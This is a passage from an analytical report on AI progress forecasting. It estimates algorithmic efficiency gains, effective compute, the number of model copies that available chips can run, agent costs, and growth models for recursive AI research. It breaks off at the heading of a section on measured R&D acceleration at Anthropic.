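The total gain is well documented, but the split is a guess. Without the hardware contribution, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, close to Gundlach's figure of 2.2-fold a year for the speedrun with data included.

Ho also thinks that data explains much of the progress, but estimates a far higher total, about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms seem to have changed. Six years at tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two networks have much in common. Synthetic data and distillation could account for some of that millionfold gain. Ho's estimate also relies on benchmark scores, which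 respond much more than loss does to training data chosen for the task. The lower estimates are therefore better supported for pretraining, and the higher ones may be right for benchmark performance.

### Calculating effective compute

To combine these rates with growth in compute, a forecaster has to choose one that measures progress at the frontier and leaves out hardware.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Problem when multiplying by growth in training compute |
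|---|---|---|
| Compute for a given loss, from the 2024 regression | 2.8× | Part of the gain comes from growth in compute |
| The same, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1× | A large part comes from growth in compute |
| Compute for GPT-2's loss, with fixed data | 1.6× | Leaves out data and post-training |
| Compute to match an earlier model's score | 16× to 60× | Followers can learn from the frontier |
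| Price of a given score | 5× to 13× | Includes cheaper chips and competition |
| Price of a given score, adjusted for both | 3× | Describes running models, not training them |

Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, the usual figure, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year and doubles in a little over three months. Effective compute would grow six- to eightfold a year using the speedrun's figure of 1.6-fold for efficiency, and 40- to 50-fold using Ho's figure of tenfold.

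Scale-dependence suggests a correction to the usual threefold estimate. With an s of 0.35, fivefold growth in compute alone would produce a 1.75-fold gain in measured efficiency over LSTMs. That gain is already part of how today's Transformers respond to compute. To express effective compute in units of today's models, a forecaster should therefore divide the threefold figure by 1.75, which leaves about 1.7. Effective compute would then grow about ninefold a year instead of 15-fold, and double every 3.8 months. This correction depends on the same long extrapolation as the 352-fold figure, so it indicates the likely direction of the error more reliably than its size.

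Price trends already include the effect of better chips, which are one reason prices fall. If the price of a given score falls 13-fold a year, a fixed budget buys 13 times as much work after a year, and multiplying by another 1.5 for better chips would count them twice. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in newly sold capacity also includes better chips, and only 1.7-fold of it comes from higher spending. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the work that a year's spending can buy therefore grows 13 × 1.7, or 22-fold, each year. Multiplying 13 by 2.5 instead gives 32-fold, which would make the forecast more than three times too high after three years.

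## How many copies of a model can be run

To compare AI with a human workforce, forecasters need a head count. The number of copies of a model that can work at the same time is

N = T/v

where T is the number of tokens per second that the available chips can produce with that model, and v is the number that each copy produces. A copy is one stream of output with its own context, the text that the model takes into account as it writes. Many copies can run on the same chips and share one stored set of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers.

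### From chips to copies

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates T for the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. It assumes all of them run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. Epoch AI calculated how long the chips would need for the arithmetic and for moving data in and out of memory, and used the longer time. It then adjusted the result to match 111 test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

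The last column below divides the results by 50 tokens per second, a typical speed for a commercial model.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million |

The first row resembles ordinary chatbot use, the second an average request from a coding agent, and the third a long agent session. The number of copies falls fortyfold from the first row to the last because a model has to process its context before generating output. With a context 16 times as long, the chips have to process 16 times as many context tokens for the same amount of output. Each token also takes more computation, because the model compares it with all the tokens before it.

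Long contexts also slow down text generation, because at each step of the output the chips have to reread the whole memory cache that holds the model's data on the context. For Kimi K2.6, this cache takes about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and would take 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000.

The count of 10 million may be too low for agents, because Epoch AI assumed that every request starts without a cache. An agent that keeps its cache from one step to the next avoids rereading much of its context. The estimate also leaves out 60% of the world's computing capacity. If the other chips performed equally well, the range would be 25 million to 1 billion copies. On the other hand, companies need many of their chips for training and experiments, and running each copy faster than 35 tokens per second can reduce the total output.

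### Why published estimates differ

Forecasters can also estimate T from a training run, because the chips that trained a model can later run it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and writing a token takes about two per parameter. If a model with P parameters trains on D tokens for L seconds, its training chips can then produce

T = (6PD/L)/(2P) = 3D/L

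tokens per second, if they work as efficiently as they did in training. The size of the model cancels out. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this approach for GPT-4. Davidson's assumptions amount to 10 trillion training tokens and 115 days of training, which gives 3 million tokens per second, or 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens per second each.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI companies would be able to run perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". His estimate is so high partly because he assumed that a person thinks at only 100 tokens per minute. In the same year, Dario Amodei wrote that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

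*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a more detailed estimate for a leading AI company at the end of 2027. In the summary, Dean predicts that the company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. The detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which is less than half the total output.

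| Estimate | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 | 10 | 3 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million | 1.7 | 170 million |
| Dean, detailed table | 600,000 | 430 | 260 million |
| Dean, summary | 1 million | about 670 | 670 million |
| Epoch AI, average agent request | 120 million | 50 | 6 billion |

Aschenbrenner's count is about 170 times as high as the one in Dean's table, but Dean's copies would produce more text in total, so a count of copies means little without the speed at which each copy runs.

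Running each copy faster reduces the chips' total output. On 1,000 of the inference chips that Dean expects in 2027, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster copies produce about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, because the chips serve fewer copies each time they load the model's parameters. A company might accept that loss for work in which each step depends on the one before.

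Dean's token count is plausible. It assumes chips equivalent to a million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that this much capacity could already produce about 750 million tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 on average agent requests. Dean's assumption that a superintelligent model will need little enough compute to run near that rate is more doubtful. Dean expects the best model to shrink from the equivalent of 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming vastly more capable, which depends on AI having already sped up research enormously.

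### Growth at a fixed capability

Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a given model at a fixed context length to grow 3.4-fold a year. The computing speed of installed chips is growing at that rate and their memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so computing speed eventually becomes the limit. The 3.4-fold figure may be slightly high for a forecast starting now, because growth in the total stock of AI chips has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year.

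Demand seems to be growing much faster than supply. Google handles about 1.2 billion tokens per second and all providers together about 5 billion, and both figures have been growing roughly tenfold a year. If there are 25 input tokens for each output token, about 190 million of the 5 billion are output, a thirtieth of the 6 billion in the middle row of Epoch AI's estimates. But if demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand will catch up in about three years.

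A shortage could come sooner for agents. Epoch AI calculated that if every software developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion written tokens per second. At the longest context length, the chips can supply only 500 million. In a shortage, anyone who wanted to run a million copies for research would have to outbid other buyers of the same chips.

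More efficient models let the same chips run more copies at a given level of capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year, with inference compute growing 2.5-fold and efficiency tenfold. They based the efficiency figure on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.

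This counts hardware progress twice, because better chips are already part of why prices fell. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar. Dividing the tenfold gain by 1.35 gives about 7.4, so the number of running copies would grow about 19-fold a year.

They also give a theoretical argument for the tenfold gain, saying that effective training compute grows tenfold a year and that each doubling roughly halves the cost of running a model of given capability. But the calculation in their footnote gives a different result. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model with half the parameters also needs half the training data, so halving the running cost takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. A tenfold gain would then make models only √10, or 3.2, times cheaper to run. That is close to the threefold yearly gain that *The Price of Progress* found after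 removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition.

With more recent figures, the result depends mainly on how much of the fall in prices reflects efficiency:

| Calculation | Growth in physical capacity | Gain in efficiency | Growth in copies per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2.5× | 10× | 25× |
| The same without cheaper chips | 2.5× | 7.4× | 19× |
| Roodman's price trend without cheaper chips | 3.4× | 8.7× | 30× |
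| Efficiency without cheaper chips or competition | 3.4× | 3× | 10× |
| The same with slower growth in chips | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× |

The third calculation probably overstates growth, because accepting a lower profit doesn't give sellers the capacity to run more copies. About tenfold a year is therefore a better central estimate than 25-fold. After three years, tenfold growth gives 1,000 times as many copies, while 25-fold growth gives almost 16,000 times as many.

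Even after the correction, AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is growing 600 times faster, based on growth rates of 2,400% and 4% a year. Measured in doublings per year, the ratio of AI growth to human growth is about 80 if AI research effort grows 25-fold a year and about 60 if it grows tenfold.

### Copies of the newest model and their cost

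These rates apply to a fixed level of capability. The number of copies of the newest model grows much more slowly, because developers use part of each gain to make the model larger. If data and parameters grow in proportion, D increases with the square root of training compute. By the formula T = 3D/L, fivefold growth in training compute then raises the training chips' output only 2.2-fold (√5) for runs of the same length. Aschenbrenner instead assumed that the best model's price per token would stay about the same. In that case the number of copies would grow only as fast as spending, which is growing about 1.7-fold a year for the largest data-centre builders.

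Kimi K2.6 was behind the frontier. It scored 152 on the ECI, close to GPT-5's score from August 2025 and eight points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per token for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Kimi's seller charged close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 cost almost four times as much to run, and the same chips could run about 3 to 100 million copies of it, compared with 10 to 400 million copies of Kimi K2.6.

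Newer models also write more for each task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimates that over seven years parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and tokens per task about 100,000-fold. If every parameter were used at every step, computation per task would have grown 400-million-fold, or 17-fold a year. Efficiency gains have offset part of this, and the tasks have become much longer.

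Ord compares agents by their hourly cost to see whether longer tasks are worth the extra expense. An agent's hourly cost is the cost of attempting a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the time the task takes a human. Ord read the costs from a METR chart of how each model's horizon rises with spending, rather than using METR's total spending, because METR keeps paying for tokens until a model stops improving, and sometimes well beyond that point.

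Each model has a cheapest hourly rate, which Ord calls its sweet spot. Past that point, each further dollar adds less to the horizon.

| Model | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost of longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 near its maximum horizon |
| GPT-5 | | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |

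Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the maximum horizon. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects rising spending, and practical use will fall further behind it. The evidence is limited because the chart covers few models, METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from the price of o1, and Ord compared costs with horizons rather than release dates.

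Falling prices would make the delay fairly short at first. At $350 an hour, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as a person. If the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimates for benchmark scores, the gap would close in about five months. Even a model that cost 100 times as much as a person would match the human rate in under two years. But an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so the cost per finished task is at least twice the cost per attempt. If each new model starts at a higher multiple of human cost, the delay lengthens, as Ord expects.

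### When copies amount to labour

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade if total research effort roughly doubled every year. At a fixed level of capability, the number of copies grows 7.5-fold a year even at the lowest rate calculated above. The number of copies of the newest model may only roughly double each year. Copies add to research effort only if they can do work that the research still needs.

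Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. The standard economic model of research implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, both of which the research needs. Even with unlimited copies, research capacity can't exceed

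L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

L is the capacity of the human researchers alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited copies raise research capacity to at most about six times L if they can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times L if they can do 90%. While α is low, making models more capable therefore adds far more capacity than running more of them.

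Extra copies also tend to repeat each other's work. An agent may be able to improve a program more cheaply than a person on a budget of $1,000, but METR argues that running it twice wouldn't double the gain, because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once the first run has found most of them, the second has little left to do, whereas people can go on to harder ones. This would explain why agents have outperformed people on small budgets and fallen behind on large ones.

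Copies of one model are also likely to fail on the same tasks, since repeated runs of a task in METR's tests usually all succeed or all fail. If a model has a 50% success rate because it always solves the same half of the tasks, a thousand copies will solve only that half. If each attempt at a task instead had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise the correct result.

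Many research tasks also need experiments, which use chips that could otherwise run more copies. When METR had agents try to speed up NanoGPT training, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Dean expects that in late 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments and only 6% to run AI researchers, because running more of them would leave too little compute to test their ideas.

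MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that parallel effort has diminishing returns and that some experiments, such as drug trials, can't go much faster. But they argue that abundant AI labour would design better experiments and get more from existing data, and that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments. They also point out that a company can use its chips to run fewer but smarter copies, so counting copies at a fixed capability may understate the growth in labour. Their reply is strongest for theoretical work whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical proofs. In AI research, experiments need the same chips as the copies, so the number of copies could grow much faster than the amount of useful labour.

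### Distinct models above a compute threshold

"Model count" can also mean the number of distinct models trained with more than a given amount of compute. Regulators use such thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass that level, in February 2025.

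| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the sizes of other runs would be spread out below the largest much as they were from 2010 to 2024. It counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model.

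The count rises so steeply mainly because the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, while the number of notable models released each year grows by only 18%. The number released each year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by 11% a year, to 11 in 2030. A regulator who wanted to cover only models near the frontier would therefore have to keep raising the threshold.

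## Models of slowing and accelerating growth

Growth in compute will probably slow within a few years, which should lengthen the doubling time of the task-length horizon. But running copies of AI systems could take over part of AI research, which should shorten the doubling time. Economists and forecasters have built growth models that estimate both effects. The models differ mainly in whether they assume research depends more on labour, which AI could supply, or on experiments, which use chips.

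### When compute grows more slowly

The prediction in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that halving compute growth would halve horizon growth follows from two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends on effective compute, or training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second is the standard economic model of research, applied to algorithms:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

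E is the compute spent on experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, k × E^λ × A^(−β). This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so efficiency settles at

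g_A = (λ/β) × g_E,

where each g is a logarithmic growth rate (ln 4 for a quantity that quadruples every year). If the horizon is also a power of effective compute, with exponent γ, then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A).

Finally, suppose that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, which grows at rate g. Then

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The factors multiplying g are constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Slower growth in compute slows the horizon's growth both by limiting the size of training runs and by holding back the search for better algorithms.

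If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, g would halve, from ln 4 to ln 2, and a horizon that now doubles every 3.6 months would double every 7.2 months. A fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold would lengthen the doubling time to 6.3 months. A fall from fivefold to 1.5-fold, the rate that would remain if spending on chips stopped growing, would lengthen it to 14 months.

The derivation assumes that γ stays constant as compute grows. To check this, the paper compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, in which each developer used the same algorithms for every size. After a correction for how well each model's size matched its training data, γ was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon 2.8 times as long. A single slope for both families accounted for 95% of the variation within each family and benchmark. But most of these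 horizons came from benchmark scores, and a curve in which γ falls as compute grows fit slightly better.

The paper then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, as it would if the trend continued. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow period. If γ falls with compute, the delay for even a one-week horizon increases from two years to seven.

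METR's later results suggest that those dates are too late. If the time horizon keeps doubling at METR's latest rate, it will reach one month in September 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. The slowdown would then mainly delay horizons of a work-year or more.

Those results also raise a problem for the proportional rule. If γ is 0.45, effective compute must grow about 160-fold a year for the horizon to grow tenfold. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 32-fold, about three times Ho's estimate of tenfold. Horizon growth sped up after 2024 but compute growth did not, so the ratio between the two growth rates can't have been constant.

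The model also deliberately leaves out AI's contribution to research. In the model, only experiments improve algorithms, so adding a million AI researchers would not change the forecasts. The forecasts therefore apply only until AI's contributions to research create a feedback loop, if they ever do. The results change little when the model includes human researchers, whose numbers can keep growing while compute growth slows. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

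### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning

One explanation for the speed-up after 2024 is that developers had found a new way to use compute, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The first reasoning models used little compute for this, so developers could increase that amount much faster than their total compute.

Such an increase can't last long. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 50-fold a year, while the total grows fivefold. Its share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total, and in practice the limit comes earlier because pretraining needs compute too. On this view, the gains in horizon length remain, but growth returns to the older, slower rate.

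If horizons doubled every 3.6 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about nine times as long as the old trend predicted. If the seven-month pace then resumed, they would stay about nine times as long, which is equivalent to a head start of almost two years. Some forecasters who made this argument in early 2026 expected the seven-month pace to return in 2026 or 2027.

The slower trend had not returned by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. Reinforcement learning could still have had room to grow, or its contribution could have been fading while pretraining gains replaced it, since OpenAI's pretraining improved steeply in 2026. The share of compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning would show which explanation is right, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,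 note that developers have published little about how its results scale.

The argument also assumes that nobody finds another source of progress that needs little extra compute. Reasoning training was one, and a forecaster in 2023 who extrapolated from compute alone would have missed it. Still, a forecast that horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months while compute growth slows depends on further discoveries of that size, or on AI helping to make them.

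### Horizons that reach infinity

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues that horizons could grow superexponentially even before AI automates research, because a long task may need few skills beyond those for a somewhat shorter one. An agent may have to learn to plan and to test its work to move from one-hour to two-hour tasks, but moving from one-year to two-year tasks may take little more than doing the same things for longer.

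Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the argument in terms of recovery from mistakes. An agent that always notices and fixes its errors can keep going indefinitely. A simple version of this idea is

h = ln 2/(m × (1 − c)),

where m is the number of serious mistakes per hour of human time and c is the share that the agent corrects. Raising c from 0 to 50% doubles the horizon h. The next doubling takes only 25 percentage points, and the one after that 12.5. If c rises steadily, the doublings come faster and faster, and at 100% the horizon is infinite.

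The weak point is the assumption that c would rise steadily. Halving the remaining errors may take the same effort each time, as often happens in engineering, in which case h grows exponentially. Redwood Research thinks that software tasks with easily checked results are already in the superexponential regime at 50% success, because agents can keep testing and revising. On many other tasks, agents make poor judgements and don't recognise them.

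To turn this idea into dates, suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it. The time needed for n doublings is

t = d × (1 − q^n)/(1 − q),

and infinitely many doublings take d/(1 − q) months. The table starts from 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Work-month | Work-year | 100 work-years | Infinity |
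|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 9.5 months | 22 months | 46 months | never |
| 5% shorter | 9.1 months | 20 months | 35 months | 72 months |
| 10% shorter | 8.7 months | 17 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| 20% shorter | 8.0 months | 14 months | 17 months | 18 months |

The choice of q hardly affects when the horizon reaches one month, but it largely determines the dates of the longest horizons. With any q below 1, the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (q = 0.9), that date is ten times the first doubling time away, whether today's horizon is 27 hours or 27 seconds. A forecast of very capable AI from such a curve therefore depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

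titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the use of this kind of curve in *AI 2027*. A reader of the forecasters' blog objected to infinity itself: even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon might go from 10 years to 100 or 1,000 but would always be finite. AI Futures Project replied that exponentials are more common in general but that a superexponential suits the approach to human-level general AI.

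The objection that a time horizon cannot literally be infinite is the weaker of the two. An agent that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would have no finite 50% horizon, but its abilities would still be limited. The objection that the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the growth curve is much harder to answer, because there is little sign in METR's data that doubling times are still shrinking.

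AI Futures Project's rebuilt model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecasters' earlier model had, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point. They count coding as fully automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's newer data showed faster growth.

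Forecasts still depend heavily on the assumed shape of growth. When one user of the December model set horizons to grow exponentially with effective compute, the same milestone moved to 2042. By August 2026 the forecasters had concluded that different degrees of superexponential growth lead to vastly different predictions (*q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue*, 2026). They now also extrapolate AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. For the speed-up, they estimate how quickly the speed-up factor minus 1 doubles and extend that trend to the level they expect at full automation. This method still relies on extrapolation, but it avoids having to guess which horizon counts as full automation.

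### Returns to research effort

If AI does the research, doublings can get shorter through a feedback loop that researchers can try to measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI. In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth asked whether this loop could speed up progress with no additional chips, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion.

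Their model uses the same research equation as before, with total research effort R in place of experiments:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ

The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. In words, if the research done so far doubles, efficiency doubles r times.

Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows without stopping when r is below 1.

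Tadepalli collects published estimates of r:

| What the study measured | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields (Davidson and Eth) | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

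Most of these ranges include 1, and the data behind them are poor. The figure for language models comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measures research effort by the number of published papers. Papers on language miss ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision work that the Transformer's residual connections drew heavily on. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

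Their second method used OpenAI's growth in staff and compute. In logarithmic terms, staff grew 0.85 a year and compute grew 1.3. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, effort grew about 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew 1.1 a year, and dividing this by the growth in effort gives an r of about 0.95. This estimate excludes the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

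Tadepalli's own estimate separates two conditions, because cheap copies help only with tasks that AI can do. AI has to become more efficient fast enough, and the share of research that only people can do has to shrink fast enough. At Tadepalli's central values, the return for the first condition is barely above the required 1, while the return for the second is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Tadepalli also finds that better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

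The capability estimate depends on METR's horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, and infers from METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That inference uses only the 96 tasks with timed human attempts, few of which are long. Real research probably contains more long work than this sample does, so each doubling would automate less. But the capability return would still be about 1.4 if this input were at the bottom of Tadepalli's range and the other inputs were unchanged.

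Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with returns to research of about 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which the researchers consider too high. Even that is only about 9% per point over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the researchers' estimate, the loop was therefore not yet self-sustaining, but the gain per point appears to be rising.

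### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

These calculations mostly assume that AI labour can supply research effort. If research also needs experiments, and the number of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers contribute less. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which compute provides two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third. Only the labour part grows in a software-only loop, so their estimates of r have to be divided by three, which puts all the central values below 1.

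A harder bottleneck would also put a ceiling on the speed of research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, starts from an economic formula for output made from compute K and labour L:

speed = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, increasing one input alone can raise the speed only up to a limit. If K stays at 1 while labour grows without bound, the L term shrinks towards zero and the speed can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

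| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.5 | 4× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.15 | 102× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI cited an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about sixfold. Davidson objects that such estimates come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. A much larger research workforce could stop bad experiments early and learn more from small ones. As algorithms improve, the same chips can also run more experiments at a given level of capability.

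A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips for a decade, so the world can run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck. But total compute grew throughout that decade, so we can infer little from it about research with a fixed stock of chips.

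Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would mean the bottleneck has little effect in the early stages. He still gives only a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion large enough to raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily compute and labour can replace each other, using data on wages, compute prices and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of their costs fell. This suggests that compute can replace labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (values above 1 mean that the inputs are substitutes).

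The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of compute. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share on them, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useless without each other. Whitfill and Wu fitted both versions to the same 27 observations.

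The data aren't enough to tell which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That ratio determines the number of near-frontier experiments, so if it changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Direct evidence about algorithms also supports the bottleneck. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, which suggests that some improvements may give little benefit until there is enough training compute, however many researchers look for them.

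A feedback loop could also accelerate progress for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which two processes each use half of a company's training compute. If AI can speed up only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, however good AI becomes at that process. These temporary accelerations are most likely in work where a program can check results quickly. Most of METR's tasks can be checked this way, so its chart could steepen while AI improved much less at other work.

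Growing revenue could relax these limits by paying for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several sectors whose research helps one another. They find that automation can offset diminishing returns through links between sectors, which a software-only model omits. These feedback loops are slower because they require building chips and data centres.

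Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guess that a software loop would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on the same uncertain values of r.

The horizon trend could continue on much less than that. If compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute can keep its present pace with efficiency growing sixfold a year instead of threefold. Efficiency progress would then be 63% faster on a logarithmic scale, which is possible even with ρ at −1, where the speedup is capped at twofold. AI research assistance could therefore make up for the expected slowdown in compute growth without causing an explosion. But because ideas get harder to find, the assistance would have to keep increasing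 to maintain that rate of efficiency growth.

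## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Growth models can't show how much AI already speeds up AI research, because measuring that requires records that companies keep private. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its records. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers used AI. Outsiders can check part of the evidence for the speed-up, but very little of the evidence that AI use was the main cause.

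### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

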